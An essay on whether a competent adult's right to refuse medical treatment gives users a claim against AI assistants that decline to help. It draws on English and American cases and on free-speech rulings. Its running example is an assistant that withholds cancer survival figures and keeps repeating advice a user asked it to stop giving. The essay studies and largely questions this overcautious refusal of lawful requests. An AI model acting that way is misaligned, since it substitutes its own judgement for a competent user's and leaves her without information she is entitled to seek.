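# Does the Right to Refuse Treatment Give Users a Claim Against AI That Declines to Help?

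## The argument from the body, and the terms it uses

In England, the United States and many other countries, a competent adult may refuse medical treatment, even if it would save her life. A common explanation is that treatment without consent invades the body. AI assistants, the chatbots people now ask about their health, also deal with adults who have made up their minds. An assistant sometimes withholds information, declines a task or repeats a warning for the user's own good, but none of these involves touching the user. Medical law, free-speech law and moral philosophy all bear on whether the user still has a right to the help, and on what such a right could be based on if it doesn't depend on the body.

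Suppose a woman with cancer, an adult who understands her condition, has lawfully declined chemotherapy. She asks an AI assistant for the survival figures for her cancer without treatment and for a plan for a long water-only fast. She also asks it to stop advising her, in answer after answer, to see an oncologist. The assistant may withhold the figures, decline to write the plan and keep giving the advice. The term "AI caution" covers all three responses, provided the reason for them is her own good.

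People do ask chatbots such questions. HealthDay's *Study Finds AI Chatbots Can Give Misleading Health Advice* (2026), a news report on a test of several popular systems, gives "Do I really need chemotherapy?" as its first example. The researchers found nearly half of the answers to health questions flawed or incomplete, and rated about 19.6% highly problematic. A company might withhold survival figures because its assistant could get them wrong, rather than because it thinks the woman is better off not knowing them.

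### The argument in steps

The argument from the body runs as follows:

1. A competent adult's right to refuse treatment is near-absolute, because treatment without consent invades the body.
2. AI caution invades nobody's body.
3. So the ground of the right to refuse treatment is missing in cases of AI caution.
4. So no ground exists for a claim against AI caution.
5. So users have no claim against it, or at best a weaker one than patients have against doctors.

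The step in dispute is the one from 3 to 4, from "this ground is missing" to "no ground exists".

American constitutional law gives step 1 its clearest support. In *Cruzan v. Director, Missouri*, a 1990 Supreme Court case excerpted by Oxford University Press (2013), Chief Justice Rehnquist began from the common-law rule that touching a person without consent or legal justification is battery. He treated the requirement of informed consent to treatment as an expression of the same idea. The right to refuse is better described as "near-absolute" than "absolute", since the Court weighed the patient's interest in refusing against the state's interests.

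The closest legal model for the whole argument is the U.S. Supreme Court case *Vacco v. Quill* (1997). Three New York doctors argued that because the state let patients refuse life-saving treatment, it also had to let doctors prescribe lethal drugs to competent, terminally ill patients who wanted them. The Court disagreed. Rehnquist wrote for the majority that the right assumed in *Cruzan* rested on "bodily integrity and freedom from unwanted touching," not on a general right to hasten death. The right to refuse treatment therefore did not support a right to assistance.

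That reasoning matches steps 1 to 3, with assisted suicide in place of AI caution, but the Court did not take step 4. It relied on a companion case to find that New York's ban infringed no fundamental right, and it gave separate reasons for the ban, such as protecting vulnerable people from pressure to end their lives. Justice O'Connor, concurring, left open whether a competent person in great suffering has a constitutional interest in controlling the circumstances of her imminent death. The justices were also reviewing a criminal statute, and asked only whether it was rationally related to a legitimate end. *Vacco* is therefore weak evidence about what a company owes to a user who wants survival figures.

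Step 4 does not follow logically from step 3. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights*, an employment contract gives an employee a right to her wages. An employer who withholds them wrongs her without touching her, so some rights have grounds other than the body. The example shows that someone has to look for such a ground before concluding that the woman with cancer has none. It doesn't show that she has one, since the employee has a contract that promises her the money and the woman may have nothing comparable.

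Step 5 treats "no claim" and "a weaker claim" as one conclusion, but they need different premises. The conclusion that the user has no claim depends on step 4, which is incompatible with the user having a weaker claim, because even a weaker claim must have some ground. Someone could reject step 4 and still think the user's claim is weaker, because she believes that autonomy supports both the patient and the user and that the invasion of the body strengthens the patient's claim.

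Step 1 is also open to challenge. MacDonald (2015), in *Kings College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust v C and V*, explained the English right to refuse in terms of the value society places on personal autonomy, and cited John Stuart Mill for the view that the individual is sovereign over "body and mind". If autonomy is even part of the explanation, part of the reason for the right may still apply when nobody touches the patient.

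Sheather, an ethics manager at the British Medical Association, reads the right differently in *Autonomy and the right to refuse life-sustaining treatment*. Lord Donaldson, an earlier English judge, had held that a patient's right to refuse treatment stands even if her reasons are irrational or non-existent. Sheather thinks such a right looks less like a right to govern oneself than a right to be left alone. His reading would give little support to the woman's first two requests, which ask for help, and perhaps some to her request that the advice stop.

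### Capacity, the body and autonomy

Capacity is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision, and a competent adult is one who has it. In England and Wales, under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a person lacks capacity if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain leaves her unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate a decision. The law presumes that a person has capacity until someone shows otherwise, and an unwise decision alone does not show that she lacks it. The test applies to one decision at a time. The woman might have capacity to decline chemotherapy in March but lack capacity to decide on a fast in June, if her illness had affected her mind in between.

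MacDonald's case shows how much latitude this allows. The patient, C, had damaged her liver and kidneys in a suicide attempt and was refusing dialysis, although one of her doctors put her kidneys' chance of recovery at 85 to 95%. Two psychiatrists thought her unable to weigh that prognosis. MacDonald concluded that she had weighed it but given it no weight beside things that mattered more to her, and he dismissed the hospital's application. He also found that C's doctors had not always given her hopeful news, so her fear of a life on dialysis was not irrational. What others have told a person can therefore affect whether her decision looks competent.

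In the example, the woman with cancer is assumed to be competent to decide about both the fast and the chemotherapy. A real company sees only what she types and may doubt that she is competent. That doubt may be a reason for caution, but it is different from thinking that a competent woman should not have what she asked for.

The refusal right is a competent person's right not to be treated without her consent. The argument bases this right on bodily integrity, the interest in not having others touch, enter or alter one's body without consent. *The child's right to bodily integrity* (Earp, 2019) defines an infringement more narrowly, as any penetration of a bodily orifice, breaking of the skin or alteration of physical form, and says that it wrongs an autonomous person who did not consent to it. Under either definition, a forced infusion of chemotherapy would infringe bodily integrity, while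 text on a screen, even if unwelcome, would not. The fast would change the woman's body, but she would make that change herself.

Autonomy means governing one's own life by one's own decisions and values. In medicine it overlaps with bodily integrity so often that courts and scholars tend to treat the two as the same. *The Nature and Significance of the Right to Bodily Integrity* (2017) criticises this habit and argues that breaching bodily integrity is quite different from interfering with a decision about one's body. In the woman's case, the assistant does not touch her body if it withholds the survival figures, but those figures bear directly on a decision about her body.

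Informational autonomy is the interest in obtaining or declining information that bears on one's own decisions. The term as used here does not cover control over one's personal data. The woman wants the survival figures but no longer wants to hear about the oncologist. C had also once declined information. After an earlier diagnosis of breast cancer, her medical notes recorded that she did not want to discuss the benefits and risks of chemotherapy.

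Survival figures are a central example of this kind of information. Under the *Mental Capacity Act*, the information relevant to a decision includes the reasonably foreseeable consequences of deciding one way or another, and for a patient who declines chemotherapy these surely include how long she is likely to live. But the provision is part of a test of what a person can understand, and it does not require a software company to inform her.

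Paternalism is acting on a competent person, or declining to act for her, because one substitutes one's own judgement of her good for hers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* gives three conditions: the act or omission interferes with the person's liberty or autonomy, she has not consented to it, and the only reason for it is a belief that it will promote her good. A company meets the last condition if it withholds the figures only because they might upset her, but not if it does so purely for fear of a lawsuit. Whether declining to help also interferes with her autonomy is harder to settle.

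### Claims, liberties and who owes the duty

The word "right" covers several different relations, which the American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld (1879–1918) separated. Two of them matter most for the woman's requests. In the definitions that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from his system:

- A has a liberty (Hohfeld's own word was "privilege") to do something if and only if A has no duty not to do it.
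- A has a claim that B do something if and only if B has a duty to A to do it.

The woman is at liberty to fast, to look up survival figures, and to ask a chatbot anything she likes. None of these liberties obliges anyone to answer her. If she has no claim to the figures, the company owes her no duty to supply them and, as far as she is concerned, is at liberty to withhold them. The argument "she has a right to decide, so the assistant must help" moves from a liberty to a claim, and it needs another premise to connect the two.

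Her right to refuse treatment, by contrast, is mainly a claim, which means that doctors owe her a duty not to treat her without consent. It also includes what Hohfeld called a power, the ability to change what others owe her. When she consents, she releases a particular doctor from that duty, and an injection that would have wronged her becomes permissible.

A claim against AI caution requires a matching duty, which would fall on the company that builds or deploys the assistant. The builder and the deployer may be different companies, as when a health service offers its patients an assistant that runs on another company's model. The duty could then fall on either or both, depending on who decided how the assistant responds.

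The choices in question are lawful, and their main risk falls on the person who makes them. If the woman had asked for a fasting plan to impose on her child, or for help making something that could injure her neighbours, the company could decline for their sake, and she could not rebut that reason by appealing to her claim to run her own life.

### Whether, how strong, and for what reasons

Whether users have "weaker claims" than patients involves three questions. Does the user have any claim at all? If she does, how strong is it, meaning how much would it take to outweigh it? And which reasons may the company give for declining? The answer to the second question doesn't settle the third, because many things may outweigh a weak claim without the user's own good being one of them.

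In *Refusals and Requests*, Davis and Mathison (2024) compare two patients. A Jehovah's Witness refuses a blood transfusion she needs to survive. Another patient asks his doctor for a drug that will end his life, because living on would be inconsistent with his values. They stipulate that both decisions are autonomous. They observe that most bioethicists put autonomy above well-being when the patient makes a refusal, but do the opposite when the patient makes a request.

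Davis and Mathison grant that the two patients' rights differ in strength. The woman who refuses has a negative right, an entitlement that others not interfere with her. The man who requests has at most a positive right, an entitlement that someone provide something, and positive duties generally give way more easily because they demand skill, labour and resources. They accept that overriding her refusal would be a greater wrong than denying his request. But they deny that this makes the patient's well-being matter more, or his autonomy less, once he asks for something. They add that many people would still object if the doctor were willing to grant the request. Since the burden on the doctor would then no longer be an issue, these people's objection must have been about the patient's good all along.

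On this view, a doctor may refuse a request because resources are scarce, others would be at risk, the doctor lacks the skill or objects in conscience, or the request may not be autonomous. The doctor may not refuse merely because the treatment seems too harmful for the patient, since that is for the patient to judge. The view would let a company decline to provide the fasting plan because its assistant cannot write a reliable one or cannot tell whether the person asking is competent, but not merely because the company thinks fasting is bad for her.

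The woman's claim to the figures or the plan would be positive, while a claim that the assistant stop repeating its advice would be negative, and negative rights are usually stronger. Yet C's right to refuse dialysis, which would probably have saved her life, did not protect her from persuasion. MacDonald added that her doctors remained free to go on trying to change her mind. The woman's request for an end to the advice therefore goes beyond what the refusal right secured even for a patient in hospital. Her claim to information is weaker in that it is positive, but an assistant can produce the figures in seconds, so the usual objection about labour and resources has little force.

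Davis and Mathison write about doctors, who they think have a general duty to provide care. A software company may have no such duty to its assistant's users. If it doesn't, Davis and Mathison's argument can still show that "this would be bad for you" is a poor reason to turn a competent woman away, but she would have no claim to help that the company needed to outweigh.

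## Medical law: refusing treatment, demanding it and being told about it

Besides refusing treatment, a patient may demand a particular treatment or ask to be told her options and their probable effects. Neither claim involves unwanted touching, so courts that based patients' rights on the body alone would have little reason to uphold either. English judges rejected a general right to treatment on demand in the leading case there, while American judges upheld a right to be told in a leading case of their own. Neither decision depended on whether a doctor had touched the patient. Pennsylvania's courts have interpreted the right to be told more narrowly, for a reason that does concern the body.

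### Refusing treatment

A surgeon who takes out a competent man's appendix after he has said no commits battery, even if the operation leaves him healthier. The wrong is the unwanted touch itself, so he doesn't have to show an injury. In *Matthies v. Mastromonaco* (1999), the New Jersey Supreme Court traced the requirement that doctors get consent for surgery to this right to reject an unwanted touch. It added that courts had eventually come to see self-determination as a better explanation for the requirement.

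The rule shows at least that the right to refuse treatment does not exist to protect the patient's health. If it did, a successful operation without consent would not wrong the patient.

Medical battery involves both a touch and an overridden decision, so the rule does not show whether the law is concerned with one of them or both. Suppose a doctor gives the same injection to two patients, and only one agreed to it. The physical effect may be identical, but only the patient who did not agree has a complaint, because she did not make the decision. But battery also requires a touch. A doctor who frustrates a patient's wishes by hiding a test result commits no battery, however much the result mattered to her.

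Judges' own explanations of the right to refuse treatment help a little. In *R (Burke) v General Medical Council* (2005), the Court of Appeal for England and Wales imagined a patient who does not want to die but refuses a desperately needed blood transfusion for religious reasons. The court said doctors may not give it to him: "Personal autonomy or the right of self determination prevails." The majority in *Vacco*, by contrast, based the American constitutional right on bodily integrity. The word "autonomy" in a judgment is weak evidence by itself, because courts often treat it as another name for bodily integrity, as Herring and Wall complain. Claims that involve no unwanted touching are a better test of whether the law protects autonomy itself.

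### Demanding treatment

Oliver Leslie Burke was 45 when the Court of Appeal decided his case. He had spino-cerebellar ataxia, a degenerative brain condition diagnosed in 1982. It had put him in a wheelchair and affected his speech and coordination, but not his mind. He would eventually lose the ability to swallow and need food and water through a tube. According to the medical evidence, he would probably keep his capacity until death was close, and would be able to communicate, perhaps through a computerised device. If doctors stopped the tube feeding before then, he would die of dehydration in two or three weeks, aware of it almost until the end.

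Burke had come across 2002 guidance on withholding and withdrawing life-prolonging treatment from the General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors. One paragraph left the decision to the consultant or general practitioner in charge, "taking account of the views of the patient". Under another, a doctor could judge, even when death was not imminent, that a patient's condition was so severe that tube feeding would cause suffering or be too burdensome for its benefits. Burke feared that doctors would decide his life was no longer worth living and leave him to die of thirst. He wanted them to keep feeding him until he died of natural causes.

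The right to bodily integrity could not support his claim, because he was asking doctors to put a tube into his body and keep it there, and he feared they would stop.

In July 2004 Munby J, a High Court judge, found for Burke and made six declarations, which are formal statements of what the law is. Under the first, Burke's decision that he required tube feeding, whether made while competent or in a valid advance directive, settled what was in his best interests, at least until death was imminent and he was comatose. Munby J also declared that a hospital which had taken on Burke's care would breach his rights under the European Convention on Human Rights if it refused to arrange the feeding, and that a doctor who had taken on his care must either provide for it or transfer him to a doctor who would. In the other declarations he held several paragraphs of the guidance unlawful, some because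 they did not treat a competent patient's decision as conclusive, and two because they left out that doctors sometimes needed a court's permission before withdrawing feeding.

The general idea throughout the judgment was that, resources aside, a doctor who has taken on a patient must give the treatment that is in the patient's best interests, and that a competent patient's informed wish determines what those interests are. If that were the law, autonomy would support demands for treatment as well as refusals.

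The Court of Appeal set aside all six declarations. It held that existing law already protected Burke from being left to die of thirst and that his fear had no basis. It criticised Munby J for ruling on the treatment of incompetent patients and on advance directives, when Burke was likely to remain competent until his final days and had made no directive. The judges wrote that a court "should not be used as a general advice centre". They thought no reasonable doctor who read the guidance as a whole would take it to permit what Burke feared. They also found no legal duty to seek a court's permission before withdrawing feeding. The Intensive Care Society had calculated that Munby J's criteria would lead to about ten court applications a day.

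The judges also rejected his view that a patient's best interests are the same as the patient's wishes. The two can conflict, as when a patient refuses a transfusion, and the judges preferred to keep "best interests" for an objective test, which is most useful when patients are not competent.

The judges said that a competent patient has a paramount right to refuse treatment, but that autonomy does not entitle him to insist on a particular treatment regardless of its nature. If a doctor has a legal duty to provide one, "the source of the duty lies elsewhere". The court endorsed the General Medical Council's account of treatment decisions. The doctor decides which treatments would bring the patient overall clinical benefit, offers them and explains their risks. The patient can accept one or refuse them all, even for irrational reasons or for none. If he asks for a different treatment, the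 doctor should discuss it with him, but need not provide it if she concludes that it is not clinically indicated. She should then offer to arrange a second opinion. On this account, a patient who chooses surgery over drugs is turning down one of two treatments the doctor was willing to give, not exercising a right to surgery.

The duty to feed Burke came from the common law duty of care. Once a hospital accepts a patient, its staff must take reasonable steps to keep him alive, which normally include tube feeding if he needs it to live. Burke's wish would "merely underscore that duty". A doctor who deliberately stopped the feeding to end the life of a competent patient who had said he wanted to live would have no defence to a charge of murder.

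Burke's wish to be kept alive underscored his doctors' duty to do so. Arguably, it also took away the paternalistic excuse for not performing that duty, though it did not create the duty. The court listed only two situations in which the law had excused doctors from keeping a patient alive: a competent patient refuses the treatment, or prolonging an incompetent patient's life is not in his best interests. A competent patient who asks to be kept alive is in neither situation, so his doctors cannot stop on the ground that his life has become too painful or undignified to prolong.

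Doctors can misjudge such things badly. The Disability Rights Commission told the court about Jane Campbell, a severely disabled woman who caught pneumonia in 2003. Two consultants were inclined to think she would not want artificial respiration if she needed it to live. Her husband changed their minds by showing them a photograph of her receiving her degree.

The Court of Appeal did not go as far as Davis and Mathison, who would not let a doctor refuse a competent patient's request merely for the patient's own good. In the last stage of an illness, tube feeding may fail to prolong life and may even hasten death. The court understood Munby J to have held that a patient's wish for it would still be decisive, and disagreed. It held that a patient cannot demand a treatment that the doctor considers adverse to his clinical needs, although the doctor should take into account the distress that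 overriding his wish might cause. The court therefore allowed a judgement about the patient's good to prevail over a competent patient's request. Davis and Mathison's view of which reasons a doctor may give is a proposal for how medicine should work and does not describe English law.

The decision still shows that step 4 of the argument from the body fails, because Burke had a claim to tube feeding that did not rest on a right against bodily invasion. But the claim did not come from his autonomy either, which weakens the case of the woman with cancer who wants a fasting plan. The assistant has not accepted her as a patient, as a hospital would. Even her own oncologist could decline to plan the fast if he thought it clinically wrong, once he had discussed it with her and offered a second opinion.

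### Being told

Her request for survival figures is different because she is asking for information, not treatment. The American case on this point concerns Jean Matthies, who was 81 and lived alone in a block of flats for the elderly in New Jersey. In August 1990 she fell and broke her right hip, and nobody found her for two days. The hospital called in Edward Mastromonaco, an orthopaedic surgeon. He knew that surgeons usually pinned such fractures with steel screws, but he decided against it. She was frail, and he believed her bones were too porous to hold the screws. A stroke decades earlier had also partly paralysed her right side, so she used that leg mainly to lean on. He prescribed bed rest instead, which he acknowledged was controversial.

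The top of the thigh bone soon slipped out of place. Matthies never walked again, and after two hip replacements in 1995 she was living in a nursing home, dependent on others for everything.

Witnesses disagreed about how independent she had been. The New Jersey Superior Court Appellate Division recorded in *Matthies v. Mastromonaco* (1998) that she used an electric scooter whenever she left her flat and received one delivered meal a day. Her daughter said that she "loved her independence" and did her own cooking, laundry and housework, and her dentist had seen her climb the stairs to his office. Mastromonaco thought she belonged in a care home and testified, "She wanted to live alone, but she couldn't live alone." He wanted her to be at peace and looked after by professionals.

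They also disagreed about whether he had offered her surgery. Mastromonaco testified that he had discussed it and that she had declined because she was afraid of a blood transfusion. A mismatched transfusion had caused her stroke. Matthies claimed that he never gave her the choice. Her daughter recalled him calling the fracture "just a little crack" that would heal itself, but also said he had told her that it could be pinned and that the operation was elective and could wait.

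At trial, Mastromonaco's lawyer argued that a doctor needs informed consent only to invade the patient's body, and that no reported case had applied the doctrine to a doctor who chose not to operate. The judge agreed and kept the issue of informed consent from the jury. The jurors could decide only whether bed rest fell below the accepted standard of medical care, and they found that it did not. One expert had rejected bed rest for a broken hip unless the patient did not expect to walk again, while the other had said that pinning failed 60% of the time.

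The trial judge had in effect adopted the argument from the body, and both higher courts rejected it. Mastromonaco had concluded that Matthies could not live alone, but the Appellate Division wrote that "this was not defendant's decision to make" and ordered a new trial. The New Jersey Supreme Court unanimously agreed that a new jury should hear the case. Neither court found that Mastromonaco had failed to offer surgery, since that was one of the questions for the new jury.

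In a case like Matthies's, the alleged wrong is that the doctor failed to tell the patient something she needed to know. Because a doctor can do this whether or not he then touches her, the Supreme Court treated the failure as negligence, the civil wrong of injuring someone by failing to take the care one owes them, rather than as battery, which requires an unauthorised touch. The court held that the duty depends on what the patient has to know in order to choose sensibly, not on how invasive the treatment is, and that a doctor who keeps quiet about a reasonable alternative "effectively makes the choice for the patient".

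Under the New Jersey rule, a doctor must describe the medically reasonable alternatives, including no treatment and any he does not recommend, with their probable risks and outcomes. He need only give information that would matter to a reasonable patient's decision. The court thought a doctor prescribing an antibiotic for an upper respiratory infection need not go through every other suitable drug, but one treating a cancer patient might have to discuss chemotherapy, radiation and surgery. Patients most need this information when choosing one option rules out another, and when the choice is more about how to live than about medical technique. Matthies's choice was plausibly of that kind, because an operation would have been riskier but might have allowed her to go home.

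The New Jersey Supreme Court quoted an earlier ruling that a doctor may be liable for withholding information about the harm likely to follow if a patient remains untreated. If the woman with cancer had asked a New Jersey oncologist about her survival figures, he would very probably have owed her an answer, even though she had already declined the only treatment that would have touched her. He could not have withheld the figures for fear that they would strengthen her refusal. The court cited the American Medical Association's 1981 code of ethics, which rejected the idea that a doctor may stay silent because the truth might lead a patient to forgo treatment she needs.

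The same rule gives little support to repeated warnings. Under the New Jersey Courts' model jury instructions, *Informed Consent (Competent Adult and No Emergency)* (2000), a doctor need not tell a patient of dangers she has already discovered. The duty to inform would therefore not require the woman's doctor to do what an assistant does when it advises her for the fifth time to see an oncologist. But the instructions do not forbid a doctor from repeating a warning, and he may still be free to do so.

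Medical law recognises a patient's claim even when nobody touched her without consent, but treats it as weaker than a claim for battery. A patient whose surgeon operates without any consent can sue for battery even if the operation helped her. Under the New Jersey Courts' instructions, a patient who complains that she was not told enough must prove that the undisclosed risk came about, that a reasonable person who knew of it would have chosen differently, and that the treatment, or the lack of it, caused her injury. If a doctor hid the survival figures and the woman would have refused chemotherapy anyway, she would have nothing to sue for. The test also disadvantages patients with unusual values. The court recognised the duty to inform for the sake of self-determination, but the jury has to ask what a reasonable person would have decided, which may differ from what this patient would have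 decided.

*Matthies* also leaves open what happens when the patient chooses an option that the doctor will not perform. Mastromonaco's lawyer argued at trial that if Matthies could refuse bed rest, she could compel a surgeon to carry out an operation he thought inappropriate, but the New Jersey Supreme Court did not address this argument. It wrote that the ultimate decision was for the patient, but the duty it imposed was to describe the alternatives, and nothing in the opinion obliges a doctor to carry out the one she chooses. A patient might therefore have a right to hear about surgery but no right to receive it from a surgeon who declines to perform it, which would be consistent with *Burke*. The information would still be useful because she could take it to another surgeon.

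When nurses and certain other professionals decline to take part in a patient's care because of their convictions, a 1991 New Jersey law requires them to tell the patient promptly, cooperate in transferring her and make sure she is not abandoned (New Jersey Legislature, *2023 New Jersey Revised Statutes*, 2023).

### Where the body still matters

The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania had taken the opposite view in *Morgan v. MacPhail* (1997), which joined the cases of two women. Barbara Morgan had an injection to numb the nerves around her broken ribs, and it led to a collapsed lung. Kathleen Walker had two steroid injections behind her right heel, and her Achilles tendon later ruptured. Both said that their doctors had not obtained informed consent. The court held that the doctors did not have to, because the doctrine of informed consent was based on battery and applied only to surgery. The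 majority reasoned that a surgeon cuts into a patient who is typically unconscious and unable to object, and that an injection is less invasive.

Both women had agreed to be injected, so the court was deciding what a doctor must tell a patient who consents, not whether he may inject one who refuses. Its rule had some odd results. By the time of *Morgan*, courts applying Pennsylvania law had held that doctors did not need informed consent for radiation, a blood transfusion after surgery, the use of forceps in childbirth or drugs taken by mouth.

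Justice Nigro, dissenting, pointed out that battery could not explain the majority's rule, because an injection is also a touching and a doctrine based on battery would cover it. He also argued that negligence was the better basis, because the fault in these cases was the failure to inform, which involves no touching. Both objections seem right. The majority's distinction between surgery and injections reflects how serious the invasion is, but a patient can need information as badly before a course of drugs as before an operation.

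The rule still appears to stand, though the legislature has changed which treatments it covers. A statute that took effect in January 1997, too late to apply to Morgan and Walker, requires informed consent for surgery, radiation or chemotherapy, blood transfusions, the insertion of surgical devices and experimental treatment. The Pennsylvania General Assembly kept those five categories in *Act 61* (2021). Justice Castille, who wrote the majority opinion in *Morgan*, reaffirmed in a 2002 opinion excerpted by Leagle that informed consent "sounds in battery, not in negligence". Bordas Law's *Superior Court Distinguishes Claims of Professional Negligence from Informed Consent* quotes a Pennsylvania appeal court repeating the point in 2014.

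A more recent Pennsylvania decision, *McAleer v. Geisinger Med. Ctr* (2025), softens the effect. Michael McAleer had surgery to remove a polyp, and testified that his surgeon had never mentioned another colonoscopy. His experts said that the surgeon should have used a less drastic procedure. The trial judge dismissed the claim because he saw it as really an informed consent claim. The Superior Court reinstated it, because performing an operation is separate from advising the patient beforehand, and a surgeon can be negligent in performing it. The state's Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal in September 2025. McAleer could therefore sue over the choice of operation, but the ruling did not create a negligence claim for the failure to inform.

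Courts in Pennsylvania and New Jersey would probably answer the woman with cancer differently, because Pennsylvania bases the duty to inform on what is done to her body and New Jersey bases it on her decision. Under the Pennsylvania General Assembly's list, her doctor must explain the risks and alternatives before giving her chemotherapy. She has declined it, so he has no procedure to explain, and the statute seems to give her no claim to the survival figures. In New Jersey, a doctor must also describe the option of having no treatment. In 1999 the New Jersey Supreme Court described the states that limit informed consent to invasive procedures as "a shrinking minority", which is better evidence of where American law was heading than of which side had the better argument.

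Two decisions of the UK Supreme Court are a further reason not to generalise from *Matthies*. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire* (2015), on what doctors must tell their patients, the court still spoke of bodily integrity, so the body is still part of the British explanation of the duty. In *McCulloch v Forth Valley* (2023), the court left professional judgement to determine which alternatives to a treatment are reasonable. A patient's right to hear about her options then covers only those that doctors think worth considering. New Jersey's rule is similarly limited to "medically reasonable" alternatives. A long water-only fast might well fail either test as a treatment for cancer. This is less of a problem for the survival figures, because they describe the course she has already chosen.

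### The professional relationship

Every duty in these cases fell on a doctor or hospital that had taken on a patient. Burke's claim to tube feeding would arise once a hospital had accepted him. The New Jersey Supreme Court called the failure to inform a breach of professional responsibility. Someone who asks a general-purpose chatbot a question may have no such relationship with the company behind it, which has not examined her or agreed to look after her. What the courts said about Burke and Matthies could therefore be right even if the woman with cancer has no claim against her assistant.

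This argument is different from the argument from the body, and stronger. The Court of Appeal observed that the relationship between doctor and patient usually begins with diagnosis and advice. Under the New Jersey rule, a doctor who recommends bed rest has to explain the alternatives, even though giving advice involves no touching. On this view, if the user's claim fails, it fails because the company never took on the role of her doctor, not because its software cannot touch her.

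The strength of the objection depends on who provides the assistant. A hospital's patients already have doctors who owe them information, so if the hospital provides it, the question is whether those doctors can delegate that duty to software. *Delegation of Physician Responsibility in Obtaining Informed Consent* reports that in 2017 the Pennsylvania Supreme Court ruled in *Shinal v. Toms* that physicians could not delegate the duty even to their own staff. In a passage quoted by The Hospitalist, the court said that delegation would undermine "patient autonomy and bodily integrity", because the patient would lose the chance to talk with her chosen provider. The Pennsylvania General Assembly has since allowed delegation, but only to other physicians, physician assistants, certain nurses and midwives, and the patient may insist that the physician answer her questions in person. The list does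 not include chatbots, so if a hospital's assistant withheld something a patient had to know before surgery, her complaint would presumably be against the physician who relied on it.

The general-purpose chatbot is the harder case. The New Jersey Supreme Court described treatment decisions as a shared responsibility, in which patients supply the facts about themselves and doctors supply the options. A user who describes her diagnosis to a chatbot is doing the patient's part, and she may well rely on the reply. None of these courts had to decide whether that is enough to place a duty on the party that answers. Self-determination explains why the survival figures matter to her, but in each case the judges based the duty to provide such information on the defendant's role as doctor or hospital. American courts have considered whether people have a right to information from anyone else mainly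 under the law of free speech.

Her oncologist's duty also affects how much the assistant's silence matters to her. If she is still seeing him, she can ask him for the figures, but if she stopped going when she declined chemotherapy, she may have only the assistant to ask.

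## Free-speech law: the right to receive information

If people have a right to receive information from sources other than their doctors, the woman with cancer might have a claim to her survival figures even though no company has taken her on as a patient. American and European judges recognise a right to receive information, and they base it on free speech rather than on rights over one's body. But in a leading American case and a leading European one, they applied it against a state that had stopped a willing source from speaking, not against a source that preferred to say nothing.

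### Drug prices in Virginia

From 1968, a Virginia statute made it unprofessional conduct for pharmacists to advertise prescription drug prices, and those who did could lose their licences. Prices varied widely. In Richmond, 40 tablets of the antibiotic Achromycin cost from $2.59 to $6.00, and in the Newport News area the price of tetracycline ranged from $1.20 to $9.00.

A drug retailer and one of its pharmacists challenged the ban and lost in 1969. The next challenge came from a woman who needed prescription drugs every day and two organisations with many members who used them. They argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech against the government, entitled them, as customers, to hear prices that pharmacists wanted to tell them. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed by seven votes to one in *Virginia State Board of Pharmacy v. Virginia Citizens Consumer Council* (1976).

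Justice Blackmun, writing for the majority, had to explain why customers could challenge a ban on someone else's advertising. "Freedom of speech presupposes a willing speaker," he wrote, but where one exists, the protection extends to the recipients. Both sides had agreed that some pharmacies would advertise their prices if the statute let them. Justice Rehnquist, who dissented alone and later wrote the majority opinion in *Vacco*, thought customers had no such right if they could get the information another way. Blackmun replied that the state may not restrict speech merely because listeners could seek the speaker out and ask him. He added that the customers' great need for the information, if it mattered at all, strengthened their claim.

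The state's Board of Pharmacy defended the ban as a protection for customers. It feared that cheaper competitors would drive out careful pharmacists, who spend time on services such as checking for dangerous drug combinations. It also feared that customers who shopped around would lose the pharmacist who knew their history. Blackmun accepted that Virginia had a strong interest in professional standards. But the ban could serve that interest only by keeping customers ignorant of prices, on the assumption that they would otherwise choose badly. He called this approach "highly paternalistic" and held that the First Amendment required the state to assume instead that people will see their own best interests if they are well enough informed.

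The plaintiffs' illnesses made the prices important to them, and Blackmun observed that such information could mean relief from physical pain. But the ban involved no touching, and his reasoning did not depend on bodily integrity. The customers' claim to information still prevailed over a restriction meant for their own good, so the case is a counterexample to step 4 of the argument from the body.

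Some Virginia pharmacies refused to quote their prices even over the telephone. The Board did not regard a telephone quotation as a breach of the rules, so the pharmacies were apparently free to give one. The customers in the case had asked only for information that pharmacists wished to give, so winning did not entitle a caller to a quotation. An assistant that declines to give survival figures is more like those pharmacies than like the state of Virginia.

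### Clinics abroad

Open Door Counselling and the Dublin Well Woman Centre advised pregnant women in Ireland, where abortion was a crime. In 1988 the Irish Supreme Court ordered them to stop helping women travel abroad for abortions, including by making travel arrangements or telling them the names and locations of clinics in Britain, where abortion was legal. The two organisations took the case to Strasbourg with two Dublin Well Woman employees. According to the Human Dignity Trust's *Open Door and Dublin Well Woman v Ireland*, two other women joined the application simply as women of child-bearing age, so the applicants included possible recipients of the information as well as its sources.

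In *Open Door and Dublin Well Woman v. Ireland* (1992), the European Court of Human Rights held by 15 votes to 8 that the order breached Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the freedom to receive and impart information without interference by public authorities. Given that finding, the court saw no need to examine a separate complaint under Article 8, which protects private life and is the article under which it usually considers bodily integrity.

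The order failed largely because it went too far, and a narrower one might have survived. Statewatch's *European court decisions*, a summary by a civil liberties group, reports that the judges found the order over-broad and noted that the applicants were counselling women, not advocating abortion. Women in Ireland could also find British clinics in telephone directories and imported magazines, which made it harder to argue that silencing two counselling services was necessary.

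Ireland justified the order as protecting the unborn, not the women who wanted the addresses. One of the dissenting judges argued that Article 10 could not entitle anyone to give information that helped to end an unborn life. The decision therefore shows that the right to receive information can prevail even when the state restricts it to protect others. The Virginia case is the better authority on information withheld for the recipient's own good.

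### Blocking a source and being one

In both cases, a state restricted communication between someone with information to give and someone who wanted it. In Hohfeld's terms, the customers had a claim that Virginia not interfere, and the pharmacists were at liberty to advertise or not.

If a state forbade chatbots to answer questions about cancer survival, and the company behind the woman's assistant would otherwise have let it answer her, she would be in much the same position as the Virginia customers. Survival figures are lawful information about a lawful choice, and sparing patients distress is the kind of reason that Blackmun rejected. The state would have a better case if it relied on chatbots' errors. Nobody had claimed that the Virginia advertisements would be false or misleading, but chatbots' health answers were often flawed in the test that HealthDay reported.

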